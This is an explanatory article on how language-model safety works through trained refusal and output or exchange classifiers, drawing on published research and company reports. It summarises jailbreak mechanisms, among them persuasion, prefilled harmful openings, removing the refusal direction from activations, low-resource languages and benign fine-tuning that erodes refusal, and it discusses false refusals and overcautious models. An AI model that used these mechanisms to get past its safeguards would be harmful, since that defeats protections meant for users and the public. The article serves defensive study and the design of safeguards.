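# Output classifiers and trained refusal as separate safety layers for language models

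## What are the two safety layers around a language model?

Trained refusal and output classifiers are two safeguards that AI companies use to keep a language model from giving people dangerous help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. Trained refusal means that the developer has trained the model itself to decline such requests. An output classifier is a separate model that scores each answer and can stop it before it reaches the user. Companies often add an input classifier, which scores the request before the main model answers it. The main model, which talks to the user and is protected by the classifiers, is called the guarded model.

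All of these guard against misuse by users. Companies have other safeguards for cases where a model acts against its own operators.

### Basic terms

A language model writes an answer by predicting one token after another, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it absorbs most of its knowledge there, including some that is dangerous. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the same weights further on much less material, so that the model becomes useful to talk to and declines certain requests. A tendency that fine-tuning creates is a trained disposition. Refusal is one, and it generally doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge, so the model could still produce the answer but tends not to.

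A jailbreak exploits that difference. It is a prompt, meaning the text a user sends, that gets a model to give help its safeguards exist to prevent. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sorts jailbreaks by reach. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but reaches only material that was probably harmless. A narrow harmful one unlocks one specific dangerous behavior. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a domain.

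People can disagree about how serious a given jailbreak is. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a bypass, which Anthropic classes as minor. The industry had no common scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily someone else could obtain it.

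The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a harmful answer reaches the user. Many published figures come from tests of the model alone, with no classifiers around it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier research for this and argues that it may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. Developers also test the model alone, to learn how strong that layer is by itself. OpenAI does so in the jailbreak chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model of that September, and states that the results cover one layer of several.

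It also matters whether the attacker can learn. Unlike a fixed set of prompts written in advance, an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense. OpenAI tests the model against automated attackers that do this over several turns, and counts the defense as successful only if all *n* attempts in the attacker's budget fail. This is much harder than doing well on average. A model that resists each attempt with probability 0.99 would survive 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time, and a real attacker's attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each one.

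The opposite error is a false refusal, in which the system blocks or the model declines a harmless request. Either layer can cause one, and developers partly choose the rate for classifiers. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. An attacker who narrowly evades the classifiers then gets a harmless request through rather than a dangerous one, but the classifiers also block some requests from legitimate users.

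### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to look for security flaws in a program. The request is ambiguous because defenders and attackers both make such requests.

The input classifier scores the request first. If the score is above the provider's threshold, the guarded model doesn't receive the request. On Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. If the score is below the threshold, the guarded model receives the request and, depending on its trained disposition, may help, help in part or decline. The output classifier then scores the model's response, and only text that passes goes to the user.

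Xin and colleagues write this pipeline as

$$\text{Filter}\big(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P))\big)$$

where *P* is the prompt, LLM is the guarded model and Filter is a classifier that either passes the text along unchanged or replaces it with a block. The expression reads from the inside out, so the inner filter is the input check and the outer one is the output check. In its simplest form a filter returns 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". An attack then succeeds only if

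$$\text{Filter}_{\text{bin}}(P)=0,\qquad \text{Filter}_{\text{bin}}(\text{LLM}(P))=0,$$

and a judge, either a person or another model, finds that the text coming out at the end serves the attacker's harmful goal.

The model's own refusal has no symbol in these conditions. It is hidden inside LLM(*P*). When the model declines, the output filter sees a polite refusal, correctly returns 0 and lets it through, and the attack has still failed. An attack that "passes the filters" has therefore not necessarily achieved anything. Written out in full, harm needs four things to go wrong:

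- the input classifier misses the request;
- the guarded model complies;
- the output classifier misses the answer;
- the answer is correct and specific enough to be of use.

The last condition matters because jailbreaks that fool a classifier can also make the guarded model less capable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some of these jailbreaks lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of expert-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied by jailbreak, and Anthropic expects attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

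Newer systems do not fit the formula exactly. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request that produced it, so the outer filter takes two inputs instead of one. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer, instead of the text. Some safeguards search stored conversations for patterns of misuse. They cannot stop the first harmful answer, but they can help a provider find an account that is collecting many.

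### Where each layer sits

| | Trained disposition | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In the guarded model's weights | In separate components that the provider runs around the model |
| Who can change it | Anyone who can retrain the weights | The provider |
| Usual way to update it | More fine-tuning, then new tests of the whole model | A new classifier or threshold, with the guarded model left alone |
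| What it works from | The conversation, as the model processes it | The request, the answer, both together, or the model's activations |
| What it can do | Decline, answer in part, steer toward something safer | Block, pass the request to another model, send it on for a closer check |
| If someone else runs the model | It comes along, though later fine-tuning can weaken it | It stays behind |

Because classifiers sit outside the weights, a company can sell one model under two sets of rules. Anthropic does this with its current top models, Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

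Separate components are also quicker to replace. The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and lifted them on June 30. In those 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also caused more false refusals in routine coding and debugging. In August, the company loosened its biology safeguards, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

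Trained refusal is harder to adjust in isolation, since fine-tuning for one purpose can shift behavior elsewhere, and each new version of a model may lose something the last one had. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found in November 2026 that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Trained refusal can sometimes be adjusted quickly, however. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is trained to decline a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk. OpenAI can therefore tighten the model layer for one user without retraining anything.

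The two layers also differ in how finely they can respond. A classifier produces a score, and the system around it takes a simple action based on it. A model can give a partial answer, explaining a general principle while leaving out the dangerous detail. This is usually an advantage, but a partial answer can go wrong in ways that a block cannot. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, found an example when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Some of the test requests asked for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then kept helping. The evaluators judged that this help could still be applied to the dangerous material.

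The two layers differ most when someone other than the provider runs the model. If a company publishes the weights or a thief copies them, the weights retain the trained refusal but do not include the classifiers. Whoever holds the weights can run the model with no checks on its input or output. They can also fine-tune it, which may weaken refusal even if they do not intend it to. Users of a hosted model cannot change either layer, so anyone trying to bypass them has to look for inputs that get past both.

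### A short history

Classifiers for language models began as content moderation. In 2022 OpenAI offered developers a moderation model that sorted text into categories such as hate and violence, and in 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned for similar work, with downloadable weights. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which have the much narrower purpose of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The first version required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reports that its successor requires about 1% more computing and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. By their own descriptions, both Anthropic and OpenAI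 routinely combined classifiers with trained refusal by late 2026. Anthropic lists trained refusal, classifiers and later analysis of misuse, and calls the approach defense in depth, meaning several safeguards that must all fail before harm results. OpenAI lists almost the same safeguards, and in November it used the same phrase in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The companies have not put equal effort into both layers at each step. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI invested further in the model itself. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of a gap like this can come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI notes in its system card that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets were designed to defeat earlier models, so those models should be expected to score lower.

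### When one layer misses

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also found a gap in the model's trained refusal that no ordinary user could have noticed. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests about evading DNA-synthesis checks, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them. With the full production safeguards on, the classifiers blocked all of these requests for every variant SecureBio tested. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The new variant refused every request with the classifiers off.

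How much the repair helps depends on how the model handles attacks that the classifiers miss. If the repaired model refuses most of them, users are much safer than before. But if inputs that get past the classifiers tend to get past the model too, the second layer adds little, even if the model reliably refuses requests that the classifiers would have blocked anyway.

Anthropic's results for its first Constitutional Classifiers give half of the information needed to tell these cases apart. In its tests, adding the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, so about one in twenty of the attacks that got past trained refusal also got past the classifiers. The results don't include how often the classifiers would have missed the attacks that the model refused by itself. If that rate were also one in twenty, the layers would be failing independently. If it were much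 lower, attacks that got past the model would be more likely than others to get past the classifiers, and multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates would make the system look safer than it is.

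## How does training make a model refuse, and where does it fail?

What training rewards largely determines which attacks get past a model's own refusal. Developers teach refusal with four main methods and usually combine several.

### What each method rewards

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write refusals to a set of dangerous requests, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. For a request *x* and an example refusal made of the tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, training lowers the quantity

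$$L = -\sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example, given the request and the tokens before it. This signal rewards matching the example token by token. Nothing in it measures whether an answer is dangerous. A small amount of such training can still have a large effect on plainly worded requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion weights on just 256 safety examples. Before that, the models had given harmful answers to 6% or 7% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions. Afterwards the figure was zero.

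Reinforcement learning scores whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022, people rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict those rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Later that year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human judgments about harmlessness with an AI's. In their method, Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles. A model then uses the same principles to pick the better of two answers, and its choices are used to train the reward model.

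OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points to a weakness that these methods share. The written rules are used only to label training examples, so the model has to infer the rules from many examples. OpenAI instead teaches the rules directly, starting with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers, and which has so far been trained only to be helpful. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the prompt, collects the model's reasoning and answer, and then deletes the policy from the saved prompt. Fine-tuning on these examples trains the model to recall the policy and reason about it without having it in the prompt. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a reward model given the policy grades the answers. OpenAI reported that o1, its first model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at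 avoiding false refusals.

All of these methods can still leave the model with a choice between complying and refusing, and that choice can turn on wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, then refused when a more suspicious phrasing asked for exactly the same information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 in response. It grades the answer rather than the apparent intent of the request. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance with it. Another, *h*, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful the answer is, and the reward is their product:

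$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a complete answer to a dangerous question scores *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous detail and suggests a safer route might score *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6, six times that of the refusal. Training therefore pushes the model toward the most useful answer that the policy allows.

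### What a trained model can do that a filter cannot

A filter that can only pass or block text cannot give that middle answer. Part of the benefit is that the remaining failures are less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, Yuan and colleagues found that 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These models differ in many ways besides safety training, so OpenAI also compared two models that differed only in safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers from the model with the new training as safe, compared with 87% from the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The model with the new training did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were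 mostly minor.

A trained model can also treat the same information differently depending on the conversation. Under OpenAI's revised policy, a user who asks how car thieves work may get a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user has said they want to hurt somebody, the model should decline, even if the policy would normally allow the information. A classifier that reads only the answer would have no basis for flagging that overview. An exchange classifier, which also reads the user's side of the conversation, could flag it if its training covered such cases.

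Training can also help with harms that no rule covers. A classifier for weapons-related content scores text against categories its developer chose, and a new kind of harm may fit none of them. A model that has learned to reason about a policy can apply the policy's purpose to cases its writers never considered. OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment generalized well to safety situations outside the training data. However, this finding comes from the company's own tests, and much of the research on jailbreaks is about inputs where refusal did not generalize.

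### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar inputs

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why trained refusal fails, proposes two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt can set the first two goals against the third. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can interpret some inputs that it was never trained to refuse.

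Wei and colleagues tested the idea by using it to design attacks on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts in the evaluation, including all 32 from the developers' own safety tests. The researchers concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because scale doesn't resolve a conflict between training goals and can widen the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects.

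Later work has mostly supported the second cause. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that refusal fails on inputs far from the training data. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers an explanation for this failure in reasoning models. Refusal examples contain superficial regularities, such as trigger words or formatting, that are easier to learn than harmful intent. Once the model refuses correctly using these cues, its training error is low, so little signal is left to teach it about intent.

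Competing objectives have proved easier to fix. The safe-completion reward removes one version of the conflict during training, because helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of zero. But models still tend to cooperate, and people can exploit that tendency without a technical attack.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as deference to authority. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, for help making six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone without the persuasive element. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

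Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It increased in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases ranged from 7 percentage points for the weakest principles to 36 for the strongest. The 35.3% baseline does not measure how often these models normally comply, because the researchers chose substances on which the models neither always refused nor always helped. The models were their developers' smaller ones, and the substances were drugs and a drug precursor rather than weapons.

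In an earlier study by the same group, persuasion raised compliance by GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering, from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models seem more resistant, but the earlier study also used an easier request, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes identified the flattery. Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learn this susceptibility from patterns of deference in human writing, and that raters reinforce those patterns by rewarding polite and cooperative answers.

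### The first few words

Another account concerns where in an answer the training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared pretrained models with their safety-trained versions. They gave both versions the same harmful request *x* and the same beginning of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, and compared their predictions for the next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

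$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In both the Llama and the Gemma family it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers.

Qi and colleagues took pretrained models with no safety training and made their answers start with a short refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The models had learned in pretraining that text which opens with a refusal usually continues to refuse. The same tendency makes safety-trained models more likely to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. Their rate of harmful continuations rose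 from near zero to over 50% in that case.

Qi and colleagues argue that training rarely teaches a model to stop once it has started helping with a harmful request. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by helping and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized only for answers it produces, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for what it would have done had it started by helping.

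Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, have since worked out part of the mathematics. Training changes a model most where its predictions are uncertain. Suppose that after the first few words of a refusal, the pretrained model already gives each following token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions, which limits how much training can change them, is then smaller than

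$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where *C* is a constant. As the rest of the refusal becomes more predictable, $\epsilon$ approaches zero and so does the bound, which leaves the opening words to absorb most of the training. Real models are less certain than this. In the researchers' measurements, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency in an idealized form. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds another reason. Early tokens influence everything that follows, so they receive training signal from many later predictions, while a late token receives little beyond its own.

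Qi and colleagues proposed deeper training, using example answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This improved resistance to several common attacks. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is not enough, because an answer can still become harmful after a long stretch of refusal. They want training to teach a model to recover at any point in its answer.

Other findings suggest that the model's internal response to harm is less shallow than its behavior. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart in the model's activations as the answer gets longer, at least at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The model has this information late in the answer but doesn't act on it. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), also cautions that although the evidence fits the shallow account in selected models, it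 does not establish that safety training changes only a model's style.

When a model reasons before answering, safety training can change more than its opening phrase. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow, trained a model to assess the request first, and the largest changes then appeared around the decision at the end of the assessment. But models trained to reason can still give unsafe answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used reasoning from seven teacher models to train six smaller ones, which sometimes still answered unsafely. When sampled eight times, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers also stayed closer to what the original model would have written, and picking the answer furthest from the original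 model reduced attack success by about 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. The smaller models had at most 14 billion weights and learned from another model's reasoning, so the result may not apply to the large models that companies train directly.

### A single direction for refusal

Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the model. At each step of its computation, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction in this space that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, and one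 model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

When refusal was removed from these models, their other abilities barely changed, which showed that refusal was largely separable from them. Users of a hosted model cannot remove refusal this way, because it requires access to the model's internals.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found a whole cone of directions that can control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and similar behavior, including responses to requests that were too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse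 more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, and that the harmfulness signal can survive a jailbreak that suppresses refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the finding to GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, where the internal directions that represent harmfulness and refusal are close to perpendicular.

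### When the harm signal is there but refusal is not

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, it could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that this often happens in languages with little text on the internet. They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages: ten with more than 1%, seven with between 0.1% and 1%, and six with less than 0.1%. Each language's test set had 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

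On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the most common languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least common. Gemma's refusal rate fell the least, from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the least common languages, so they had not simply become erratic. Another model classified which answers were refusals, and its labels matched those of human checkers on 92.5% of a sample of 600.

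To test whether the models fail to refuse because they understand these languages too poorly to recognize harmful requests, the researchers used the ten common languages to find the direction in the models' activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. They then scored requests in the other languages along that direction. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, even where the model usually failed to refuse. But scores for both kinds of request were shifted downward compared with the common languages, so harmful requests often didn't reach the level at which the model refuses.

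Aziz and colleagues then tried to correct the shift. They trained a small classifier on the activations and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. They strengthened the harm signal when the classifier flagged a request and removed the signal otherwise. Refusal of harmful requests in the six least common languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

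The remaining failures had more than one cause. For Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labeled harmless. For Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had flagged correctly but the model answered even with the strengthened signal. The paper's title is therefore somewhat broader than its result, which is that a missing harm signal cannot explain many of the failures. The result also comes from three fairly small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

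*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites research from the same year in which effective jailbreaks suppressed the harm signal itself. This matters for activation probes because they depend on signals of this kind.

### How later fine-tuning weakens refusal

Businesses often fine-tune a finished model for their own work on examples unrelated to safety. To measure how this affects refusal, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless question-and-answer examples and then gave it the plainly harmful requests in HEx-PHI. They tested the model as released and two versions with extra refusal training. They also compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

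| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

Full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, undid most of the refusal training with just 100 harmless examples, even though the model had started with a perfect score. LoRA, a lighter method, did much less damage at first, but the damage grew with more data. Qwen2.5-7B similarly lost refusal under full fine-tuning and held up better under LoRA. Other abilities suffered less. For a version of the Llama model trained on science questions, the score on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after the same 100 examples.

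Earlier researchers suspected that safety was lost because a few unusual training examples happened to push the weights in a direction that conflicts with it. Guo and colleagues selected 100 examples with as little of this conflict as possible, but models trained on them still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even if the first updates avoid the weights that matter for safety, the curvature of the training problem can bend later updates toward them. In this theory, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

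Fine-tuning seems to erode the last step between detecting harm and refusing. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the internal signal for a refusal still rose from layer to layer, but the signal for a compliant answer rose earlier and ended up higher. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This fits the 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens of an answer the most.

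Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, but a small number of safety examples can repair them. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. A business that fine-tunes a model can therefore restore most of the lost refusals, but only if it tests the model again and notices the problem.

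## How do classifiers work, and what can they not see?

Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals does not change a separate classifier that checks the model's output. The classifier's mistakes come from the rules its developer wrote, the examples it learned from, the part of the conversation it reads, and the score at which it blocks text.

### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it builds its classifiers, leaving out some details for security. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution. This document is different from the principles in Constitutional AI, which shape the guarded model itself. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones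 include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The allowed categories are essential for limiting false refusals, because a classifier trained without them could learn to flag chemistry in general.

A language model then turns the rules into training data. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training in refusal, to write requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic then augments the data by making many variants of each example with the same meaning and label. It translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, often several at once. It also uses a model to generate new attacks. Finally, it adds a large pool of harmless material collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

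The classifiers improved with more training data and more kinds of augmentation, and larger classifiers did better than small ones. But artificial examples may not resemble what people send. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's redesigned system, suggests that data closer to real traffic could still improve the classifiers.

When the rules turn out to be wrong, the developer can edit them and repeat the process. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company did this before loosening those safeguards in August. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that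 the new version still generally caught harmful research and dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

### Scoring an answer as it appears

The 2025 system has two classifiers, each a fine-tuned language model. The input classifier judges the request once, but the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, because chat services show users the answer before it is complete. After every token, the output classifier produces a new score that estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

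Let $t_{1:T}$ be an answer of *T* tokens, with a label *y* that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum trains the classifier to detect harm. Here *p* is the score after the first *T′* tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, the binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. The other term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It helps keep the classifier from fitting its training labels too narrowly, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

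In use, a single high score ends the answer, and the system cannot undo that decision. Sharma and colleagues therefore change the definition of the score as training proceeds:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw output at token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so each position at first has its own score. It reaches 1 after three-quarters of training, and from then on the score is the highest value so far. A false alarm early in a harmless answer then adds to the loss at every later position, which trains the classifier to raise its score only when the evidence is good. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive any training signal.

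Stopping an answer also depends on the software around the classifier. During Anthropic's public testing, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. As a result, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more dangerous exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and 100 of them are dangerous.

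| Threshold | Dangerous exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 15 more dangerous exchanges but causes 800 more false refusals, or about 53 for each additional dangerous exchange stopped. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops four more but causes 2,250 more false refusals for each. Even at 0.9, 200 of the 280 blocked exchanges are harmless, because harmless exchanges are about 10,000 times as common as dangerous ones.

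Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false refusals. On longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. The limits were 5% for single WildChat questions and for OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. An earlier prototype, built mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

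Moving a classifier's threshold trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse, but a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic says false refusals fell after its biology revision partly because the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones.

### Reading the request and the answer together

The input classifier of 2025 read only the user's side of the conversation, and the output classifier read only the model's. Later testing at Anthropic found attacks that exploited this split. A request can look harmless until the model begins to answer it, and an answer can look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the request, so both classifiers could judge their own half reasonably and still let a harmful exchange through.

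The first system's designers foresaw part of the problem and trained the input classifier to block requests for answers that would make sense only alongside the request. But this made the output classifier dependent on the input classifier. If the input classifier missed such a request, the output classifier had little chance of catching the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the exchange again as each batch of tokens in the answer arrives. The system stores its calculations for the request so it doesn't have to repeat them for every batch. The classifier needed no special training, because an input classifier trained in the usual way also worked well on whole exchanges.

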